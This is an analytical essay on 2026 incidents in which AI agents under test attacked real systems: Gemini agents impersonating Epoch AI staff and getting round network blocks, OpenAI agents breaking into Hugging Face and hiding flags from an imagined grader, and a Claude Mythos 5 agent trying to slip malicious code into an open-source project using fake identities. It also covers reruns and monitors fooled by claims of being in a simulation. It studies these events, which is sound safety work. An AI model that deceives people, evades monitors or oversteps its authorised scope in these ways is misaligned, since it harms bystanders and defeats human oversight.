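Evidence about a later model shows why the second motive deserves attention. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviews Google's safety report on that model and concludes that it is much better than before at recognising when it is being tested, though he is unsure how far this affects its behaviour. He also quotes Argon as reasoning that if it carried out a certain sabotage, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and that it must therefore not do it. The model held back, but the reason it gave was the risk of being found out, not the harm. We can't infer from this why a Gemini model stopped in May, but it shows that a model can hold back for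 a reason that would no longer apply if it expected to go unnoticed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses a similar exercise with Anthropic's model Claude, which shows how much a transcript can change the interpretation. The prompt said that there was no internet access and set no boundaries, so Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. The institute argues that Claude also carried on after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. A transcript from May showing a similar doubt followed by a stop would be good evidence for the first motive. Without one, I would put recognition ahead of the other two because it fits Google's account best, but I would not rely on it in deciding how closely to watch the model.

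### Forty agents on a live website

In the October incident, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, wanted to find out whether agents would resort to unauthorised methods when legitimate ones could not succeed. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that there were ten such problems and that the researchers used 80 agents.

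The agents were repeatedly instructed never to stop or give up. They were not instructed to break into anything or pose as anybody, according to Trajectory Labs, whose account IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* summarises. The model's built-in safeguards were switched on.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that October in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and says that the agents accessed no private data. The most detailed press account is by TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site. On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and for the private records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic but, as far as the press accounts show, did not know who was behind it until Trajectory Labs, having read the transcripts, told them the next morning.

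Epoch opened what it called an agent hotline, through which the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours the agents sent 487 messages through it. They also made 36,411 requests to an endpoint (an address where one program can ask another for data) that had been planted for them to find. A later investigation found more than 200 attempts to reach the evaluation records and at least one attempt to manipulate the site's database.

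### What the planted endpoint and the messages revealed

A planted target helps to establish an aim because ordinary visitors have no reason to use it. Someone who reaches a website by mistake may request a few odd pages, but is unlikely to keep returning to an address that serves no public purpose. Like the dud weapons in a terrorism sting, the endpoint is therefore evidence of the agents' aim but not of their skill.

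The number of requests shows that the agents were persistent, as their instructions required, but not how many separate times any of them chose to continue. The requests averaged more than three a second, or about 900 for each of 40 agents, but an agent that writes a short program can send hundreds after one decision. A single agent stuck in a loop could account for a large share of the total.

The 487 messages are better evidence, because the agents stated in them what they wanted. In some, the agents claimed to be real Epoch employees, and in others, engineers or reviewers who needed benchmark data. Together with the attempts to reach the evaluation records, the messages suggest that the agents were after the answers they had been told to find. The accounts mention no attempt to damage the site, and the search for administrators' passwords makes sense as a way to get those answers.

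The false identities are also evidence against innocent confusion. An agent that believed it was entitled to the data could have explained its real task and asked for access. Claiming to be an employee makes sense only if the agent had picked up that Epoch gives employees access it would refuse to others. Only some of the messages involved impersonation, so there may have been exceptions among the 487, and a count of the honest requests would be useful.

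Fear of detection did not stop these agents either. Once they were writing to Epoch's staff, they had good reason to think the staff knew about them. A cautious intruder would have left, but the agents used the channel to ask for the data. This makes it less likely that they were holding anything back out of caution, although they may have seen no risk in being noticed if they thought the whole situation was a test.

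The impossible task makes it harder to say why the October attack failed. No agent, however skilled, could have found the official answers, because there were none. The agents also failed to get Epoch's private data, which did exist, and either their own limits or Epoch's defences could explain that failure. A later stage of the experiment provided part of the answer.

### What happened as the restrictions tightened

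Trajectory Labs and Epoch agreed to continue on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and got back to the real site. The researchers blocked the route, and an agent found another. After a further restriction, one agent still obtained the site's public pages through an outside service.

The agents had also found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared part of the system, as OpenAI's agents had done before their July attack on the company Hugging Face, which METR (2026) investigated. TecnoAndroid reports that one agent used these messages to describe a way past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and that another followed the advice, obtained login details and completed its task. The agents could therefore break into a weak version of the site, at least when they worked together. This suggests that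 Epoch's defences were probably part of the reason they got no private data from the real site, which supports the interference reading for that part of the attack.

From 26 October, Epoch took part in further experiments knowing that the agents had internet access. The agents made over 65,000 more requests to the endpoint and again posed as staff. In a last set of tests, the researchers put agents in an environment with no connection to the outside world and gave them a fake control that appeared to be blocking the network. The agents tried to switch it off and succeeded in all three runs that finished.

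Each of these restrictions was a new difficulty of the kind the Model Penal Code describes, so stopping at one would have been weak evidence of restraint. The agents didn't stop. Some of them reached what Frank calls "I cannot" several times, and each time they looked for a way around the restriction.

On 2 November Trajectory Labs suspended all tests of this type until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company admitted it was a mistake to start without Epoch's permission and to rely on the model's safeguards without enough protection of its own.

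### Why the two incidents cannot be compared directly

Too much changed between the May and October incidents to conclude from them that Gemini had become less restrained. In May, according to TechRadar, the model stopped when it identified the systems as real. In October, some agents identified a website as a copy and went looking for the real one.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini, version not stated | Gemini 4 Argon, according to Trajectory Labs |
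| Task | Hacking inside a simulated company, according to Irregular | Finding answers that did not exist |
| Orders about stopping | None reported | Never stop, never give up |
| Connection between the real site and the task | An accident of naming | Epoch runs the benchmark |
| Public evidence | Statements by Google and Irregular | Accounts based on transcripts and on Epoch's records |

The orders are the most serious problem for a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with no scruples would persist under such orders with probability 0.95, and that an agent that would normally stop but obeys firm instructions would persist with probability 0.85. Persistence is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the first agent as from the second, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Stopping would be three times as likely from the second agent, and would be even stronger evidence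 of an agent that keeps to its limits despite its instructions. None of the press accounts describes a comparison group that received the same task without the orders.

The site's connection with the task also matters. An agent that strayed into an unrelated company's system had little to gain by staying, but the October agents had reason to think that Epoch held exactly what they needed. A copy of the website was a worse place to look than the original. They may therefore have preferred the real site because they expected to find the answers there, not because of any particular attitude to real systems.

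The models were probably different as well. GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, dates the release of Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October, five months after the first incident, though Irregular does test models before release. Epoch did not independently verify which models had attacked its site, so the identification comes only from Trajectory Labs. That company chose the model and ran the agents, so it had no obvious reason to get it wrong. The many press reports do not confirm the identification, because they draw on the same published material. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* traces the story to a 16 November article in the security publication BleepingComputer, which relied on what the two organisations had released.

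Irregular says that models strayed into real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and Google has described three such cases, while about 40 agents attacked Epoch's site on the first day alone. If the 80 agents that Punto Informatico mentions were all active that day, about half did not attack, and the press accounts don't describe what those agents did. Some may have searched only the public pages or run out of time. If any of them reported that the problems did not exist and then stopped, despite repeated orders to continue, their transcripts would be better evidence of restraint than anything Google has published about May.

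## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: holding back because of an expected check

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke in, ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the site, and copied four private code repositories. But they wanted credit on a security benchmark, and the attack failed in the sense that neither of the two main investigations shows that any of them got it.

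The investigators' two reports appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other report is OpenAI's technical report.

### A benchmark with impossible tasks

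The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a flag, a string of characters that proves it succeeded. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got in any other way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which they had not intended.

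From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Many agents with impossible tasks searched their surroundings for a way to cheat, and found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

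On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board soon joined in. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended these runs, but do not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might have been responsible until 20 July.

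OpenAI had already interrupted one round of this behaviour. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the package store to communicate. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. It rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

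The interference reading predicts this. The defenders had removed the agents' access but left them with the same impossible tasks and another store to search. The agents may also have had practice, since OpenAI says the research model had been trained while the earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but it shows that later agents can reuse tools from an attack they don't remember.

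### The flags the agents held back

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags, the strings that marked success. Another agent later extracted its real flag and confirmed that it matched the one calculated with this method. From then on, the agents on the board could produce the flag for any task, even an impossible one.

The agents held the flags back because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts. They expected it to reject any flag not obtained through the specified weakness. The agent that started the board told its successor that it had a candidate flag but had not written it because the scorer was "strict causal", meaning it would check how the agent got the flag. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a calculated flag, since they thought the grader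 would look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check in place. An agent could have got full marks by submitting its calculated flag.

The agents already had what the grader would have accepted, but a false belief about being watched kept them from using it. The scores alone could not have revealed this, because an agent that has no flag and an agent that will not submit one get the same result. An outside observer who saw only the scores after days of work would naturally have blamed a lack of skill. That would have been partly right, since nobody could solve the impossible tasks in the intended way. The warnings about poisoning are evidence that the agents were holding back, because an agent that could not work out its flag would have had no reason to avoid seeing it.

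The agents held back the flag out of caution, though unusually they did not fear punishment. They thought submitting it would be useless, so German law would not treat holding it back as voluntary stopping. They were not sandbagging either, because they badly wanted to pass.

In the hospital example, an intruder who fears being seen does less harm while the monitoring continues. At OpenAI, the expected check kept the agents from submitting a flag but gave them a reason to take many other steps. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a flag appear honestly won, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. If they had known that nobody would read their transcripts, many of them would probably have submitted their flags and finished, and Hugging Face might not have been attacked. This is a guess, and some agents had other reasons to explore.

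OpenAI could test this guess by giving new agents the same tasks and telling half of them that the grader checks only the flag. If expecting another check held the first agents back, the informed half should submit calculated flags almost at once. But nobody can currently run this test on the model that mattered most, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and says its own researchers have no access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is available, but its agents played a small part.

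Agents held back for ethical reasons much less often. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it might email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). More often, an agent noted an ethical problem and went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

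### Whether any agent got credit

By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to get past the grader they imagined. Individual agents may still have passed, because the real grader would have accepted a calculated flag from any agent that submitted it. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully investigate what the agents submitted at the end of their runs. The agents that stopped suddenly on 12 July probably submitted nothing.

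OpenAI's figures offer some indirect evidence that few passed. In all of OpenAI's attempts, no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. If an agent had submitted a calculated flag for one of them, the grader should have recorded a pass, and the task would no longer be among the 198. This holds only if the count includes the July runs and OpenAI did not remove passes it recognised as cheating. OpenAI does not specify either.

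No agent is confirmed to have got credit in July, but other evidence suggests that some may have. Shortly before it submitted, one agent considered a riskier trick and dropped it because it thought the calculated flag would very likely be accepted. It seems to have meant to submit that flag, which should have passed if it did. Also, if the creators are right that 30 to 40 per cent of the 898 tasks are impossible, at least 269 should have no legitimate solution, yet only 198 have never been solved. Either their estimate is too high or models have at some time passed about 70 or more impossible tasks by other means.

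### How the investigators inferred motive

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They ran their experiments on these records, not on live agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. They also traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had probably written them, so they could compare what an agent posted with its reasoning at the time.

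The same model labelled the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining the attack at the busiest time, the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
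| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader rather than steal answer keys.

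The labels alone are a weak basis for that conclusion. The top two reasons differ by only eight agents, and the investigators acknowledge that they were often hard to separate. Another agent's transcript might contain a solution and also show how the grader had treated it. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

Other evidence is more convincing. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they could already calculate their flags, so an answer key would have given them little. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the others learn how the grader worked. One of them had a very large budget left, and others urged it to end its run early anyway. An agent trying only to copy an answer would have kept its run going until it found one, so this sacrifice, like the bomb-makers' 200 hours of work in London, makes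 sense under only one of the explanations.

Individual agents also had their own aims. The one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped that old logs might contain "novel exploration" that would help the others. A leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break into, but lost interest when the agents it had assigned to look found no connection.

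### Answer keys or the grader

The earlier accounts described a theft of answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, while its investigation was still under way. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and that according to OpenAI they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do and was fairly cautious. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also said the models hacked in to steal the answers.

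OpenAI kept to this version in its August report, which describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The report also describes models trying to convince the evaluator that they had not cheated to get a flag, which supports the METR and Redwood account of what the agents believed about the grader.

Both versions have some support in the records, since most of the 100 agents expressed both interests. The agents also downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym, which could have served either purpose. Only the agents' reasoning showed that many of them already had an answer and wanted to know how someone would judge it. An investigator on the victim's side mostly sees which files the intruder opened, and because benchmark files were the obvious target, theft of answers seemed the likely explanation.

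The difference matters for predicting the next attempt. If agents want answer keys, a developer can protect itself by keeping the solutions out of reach. If they want to understand the grader, hiding the solutions will not help, and they may attack any system they think could contain information about the grader, including the developer's own. Clear grading rules and the removal of impossible tasks would then do more to reduce the risk.

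### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training.

By the end of the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The investigators estimate that the final set covers a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the main board, though agents also communicated in a few other places. The agents had altered some of the records, mostly in small and obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler changes.

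Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and made mistakes that they missed for some time. In one transcript, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the model but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

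OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the rest appear as paraphrases, and it withheld some details of how the research model was trained. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credit. They also admit that some of their judgment calls took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

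These gaps affect some findings more than others. The proportions in the table depend on the model's labels and could be very inaccurate. The finding that agents held back their flags is much more reliable, because it is based on messages that agents wrote to each other and acted on to their own disadvantage. The investigators concluded that the check did not exist from their understanding of how OpenAI had set up the test, and no transcript could establish this.

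### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Journalists and researchers disagreed from the start about how to describe the incident, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects some of the July debate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls it a "rogue AI incident". The argument for "rogue" is that nobody had authorised the attack and the agents knew it. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Meanwhile, hundreds of agents had set up their own system of assignments and vetoes.

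The case against calling the agents "rogue" is that they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had asked them to hack, switched off safeguards, and set some of them impossible tasks by mistake. It had also trained the research model to persist, and during training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded models for probing systems that were off limits. On this view, "rogue" suggests that the agents broke away from their training, although they were largely doing what it had taught them. The investigators also found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and reports that, in preliminary tests, its normal product setup reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

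In the transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they were outside the task, and the investigators found none that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of it. This contradicts Fortune's July article, which suggested that the models were not knowingly hacking and might not have regarded their actions as cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

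The remaining disagreement is mostly about what "rogue" means. An employee who breaks into a supplier's office to meet a sales target has gone rogue in that he knowingly exceeded his authority, but he is still working towards the target his employer set. Most of the agents fit that description. The ones that gave up their own chance of passing to help the others fit it less well, because no one had given them that goal. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating carried over from training in which models benefited from working together, which may explain why they helped each other.

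## Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer, July 2026: an attack that a person stopped

The agents that attacked Hugging Face held back their flags because they expected a check that did not exist. Less than two weeks later, during a test in Britain, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The check in this case was the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept and who refused the agent's code.

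The agent's assigned target was a simulated company network, and it seems to have mistaken two strangers' software for a way into it. Investigators therefore had to ask whether the agent knew it was attacking anyone, as well as why it failed. They could also return the agent to an earlier moment, change one fact and see what it did, which nobody could do with Aum's leaders or the London bombers.

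### 122 runs with the internet on

The main public account is the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a piece of protected data. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters against hacking requests, as OpenAI did in its own July tests.

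| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not separate attacks. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using the counts of 17 and 2 to compare the models, since AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. The runs weren't independent either, because they affected each other. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own account's login details so that other agents could use them, and later agents did. According to OpenAI (2026), the Sol agent also used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

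On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. No agent had tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI.

### Thirty-four hours

The agent began by searching the internet for words connected with the exercise. One matched the name of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Through that project, the agent found a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in its network records. Both matches were coincidences. The agent reasoned that if it hid malicious code in the software, an automatic update would carry it to a machine inside the range.

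The agent offered the project a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. When a member of the public warned that the proposal contained malware, the agent denied it and rewrote its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used a second account, posing as a user of the software, to say the code was clean, and thanked that account for checking. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also swapped in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

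The agent wrote to both maintainers under invented names and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that read the project's pages. It signed one bug report in Danish to win over a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. It also considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer closed the request anyway.

### Two aims and two reasons for failing

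The attack on the software failed because a bystander recognised the code as malicious and the maintainer listened. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier. The same method could therefore work on a project whose maintainer is busier or more trusting.

The agent had enough skill to harm strangers. The Hacker News reports that accepting the proposal would have compromised anyone who worked on the project or later downloaded the finished program. Another piece of the agent's code did run on an outsider's machine. A suspicious user opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, as a diagram reproduced by Willison (2026) shows. The agent went through three versions of the code in the proposal. Even if the last version could not have worked outside the test network, the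 agent would have made that mistake late, after other people had exposed the earlier versions.

The agent failed to solve its exercise because it was incompetent. It was following coincidences, and the software had no connection to the range, so the agent would have been no closer to the data even if the maintainer had said yes. But the attack was a near miss for the people who used the software. The agent's faulty reasoning did nothing to protect them, so judging the attack only by the agent's aim would understate the danger.

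GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt is easier to read as incompetence. Its agent put a server containing attack code on the public internet, but iTnews explains that the server used a network port that no real system of the relevant kind would have contacted. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, and nobody had to intervene.

Restraint and probing explain little of what the Mythos 5 agent did. It kept trying after the public warning, and each new version served the same purpose as the last. It edited its record, which shows that it cared about being detected by the people it was trying to persuade. That concern changed its methods but didn't make it stop. There is little sign that it was hiding from AISI, since it used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and the Tor traffic gave it away.

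### Whether the agent knew the people were real

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and in August it described the evidence as mixed. Some of the agent's reasoning suggests that it knew. In a passage that iTnews quotes, the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." It also checked that one maintainer's email address worked, and it studied when its target was likely to be online.

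Yet the agent appears to have concluded that the two developers were part of the exercise. Its plan made sense only if their software was connected to the range. An agent placed in a simulated company and told to hack it also has some reason to expect simulated employees.

| What the agent may have believed | What it intended | What should stop it next time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it reached was simulated | To deceive nobody | Clear evidence that the site is real |
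| GitHub was real, but the developers belonged to the exercise | To deceive people who were taking part | Being told that they are strangers |
| The developers were real and unconnected | To harm strangers in order to pass a test | Barriers or different training, since it already has the facts |

The false identities drew much of the press attention, but they barely help to show which of these beliefs the agent held, because a realistic exercise might also include a simulated maintainer whom the agent would have to deceive. The locksmith from the Gemini example, who picked the lock of the wrong building, did what a burglar would have done, and only his belief about whose building it was made this a mistake rather than a crime.

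### Tasks that looked impossible

In a number of the runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the range without going beyond the task's scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and the attack on Hugging Face also began with impossible tasks. An agent in that position has a partial excuse, because its instructions seem to require something they also forbid.

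In other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had everything needed to solve the task as intended. So the faulty instructions were not necessary for the behaviour, though they may have made it more common. To measure their effect, an investigator needs to know what share of all runs had them. As an invented example, suppose six of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions had faulty instructions. If 60 per cent of all runs had them, they made no visible difference, but if only 20 per cent did, runs with faulty instructions were six times as likely to include unsanctioned actions.

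AISI's instructions also gave no rules for using the internet, according to OpenAI, though they listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI explains that such rules had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. Willison is not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The term describes an agent that pursues what it was asked for by means nobody wanted, which fits all three beliefs in the table equally well.

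### Running the attacker again

Resampling lets researchers come close to returning an AI agent to a point before an attack with no memory of what followed, which is impossible with a human attacker. They cut off a saved transcript at a chosen step and let the same model continue from there. Because the model's output is partly random, the continuations differ, and the researchers can count how many lead to an attack. They can also edit one fact in the transcript and count again.

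Anthropic used the method in September on incidents from its own testing, in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. In July it had attributed these incidents largely to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. It now withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The reruns gave different results for each model:

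- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. In most reruns it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Making it clearer that they were real hardly changed its actions, though it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

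The second result is a reason for caution about Google's report that Gemini stopped at three real companies in May, because a model that usually continues may stop once by chance.

Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the package incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs that the system was real than the agent had been during the attack. The agent could therefore have interpreted the evidence better than it did, which counts against an innocent mistake. However, 34 hours of earlier reasoning might also have misled an honest agent.

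On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published analyses of the attack on the open-source project. AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the run so far, then edited it to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When asked, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, then attacked. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the target was simulated after all. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue.

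Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of reruns from one point in the transcript, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. Mythos 5 would therefore usually attack from that point, but the 83 per cent applies only to runs that reach it. Most of the 43 Mythos 5 runs in July involved no unsanctioned action.

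These results make the second belief in the table less convincing. If the agent attacked only because it thought the developers belonged to the exercise, telling it otherwise should have reduced the attacks.

A serious objection to this inference is that the reruns presumably took place in a simulation, since researchers cannot let a model attack real people as a test. A model that dismissed the warning and decided that nobody was there would have been right in the rerun, although it would have been wrong in July. Anthropic raises a similar problem with its own simulated copy of the package incident, in which newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

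The model's admissions of harm weaken the objection, because a model confident that it was in a simulation should have answered that no one would be hurt. But its answers are not very reliable. In the earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when it was told that no outside observer would see what it wrote.

I think the evidence best supports something between a mistake and full knowledge. Criminal law calls a person reckless if he knows of a serious risk to others and goes ahead anyway, and Anthropic uses the same word for what its models did. The most useful finding for forecasting is that the agent's actions changed so little when researchers changed the facts it saw, which suggests that labelling real people as real would be a poor defence against this model, whatever it believed.

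The finding also makes a written chain of thought less useful to a defender. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident because they also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

All of this comes from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. AISI said in August it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. Anthropic has signed a separate agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, covering the incidents in Anthropic's own tests. METR does not appear to have published findings from either review yet.

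### The September simulation

AISI also turned the incident into a test for other models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put it in a simulation with its cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task and then proposed an attack nobody had requested. It wrote malicious code for another party's software, built trust with harmless contributions, and used invented people to support its proposal. This time the simulated reviewer approved the code.

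Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target.

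Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Asking suggests that Astra recognised its authority was in doubt. It is harder to tell why Sol didn't ask, since it may have seen no problem or may not have cared about the answer.

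A single failed attempt proves only that a model will sometimes attack. The model might do so once in a hundred runs or nearly every time. A rate narrows this down and shows how easily an evaluator could miss the behaviour. At a rate of 6.3 per cent, ten independent runs would contain no completed attack about half the time, so a small test could easily clear Sol by luck. At 29.2 per cent, ten runs would contain none about 3 per cent of the time.

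The rate also depends less on luck in the defence than the outcome of one attack does. On GitHub, the outcome depended on whether one person read the code carefully. Repeated runs against the same simulated reviewer keep the care of the review roughly constant, so a difference between two models is more likely to come from the models.

But a rate applies to a model in a particular situation, as four results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The second result comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) and the fourth from OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

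| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's two ranges, July | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% (1 run of 35) |
| AISI's cyber evaluations, July | Attempting anything prohibited or out of scope to complete the task | 12.6% |
| AISI's simulation, September | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's test of hard or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |

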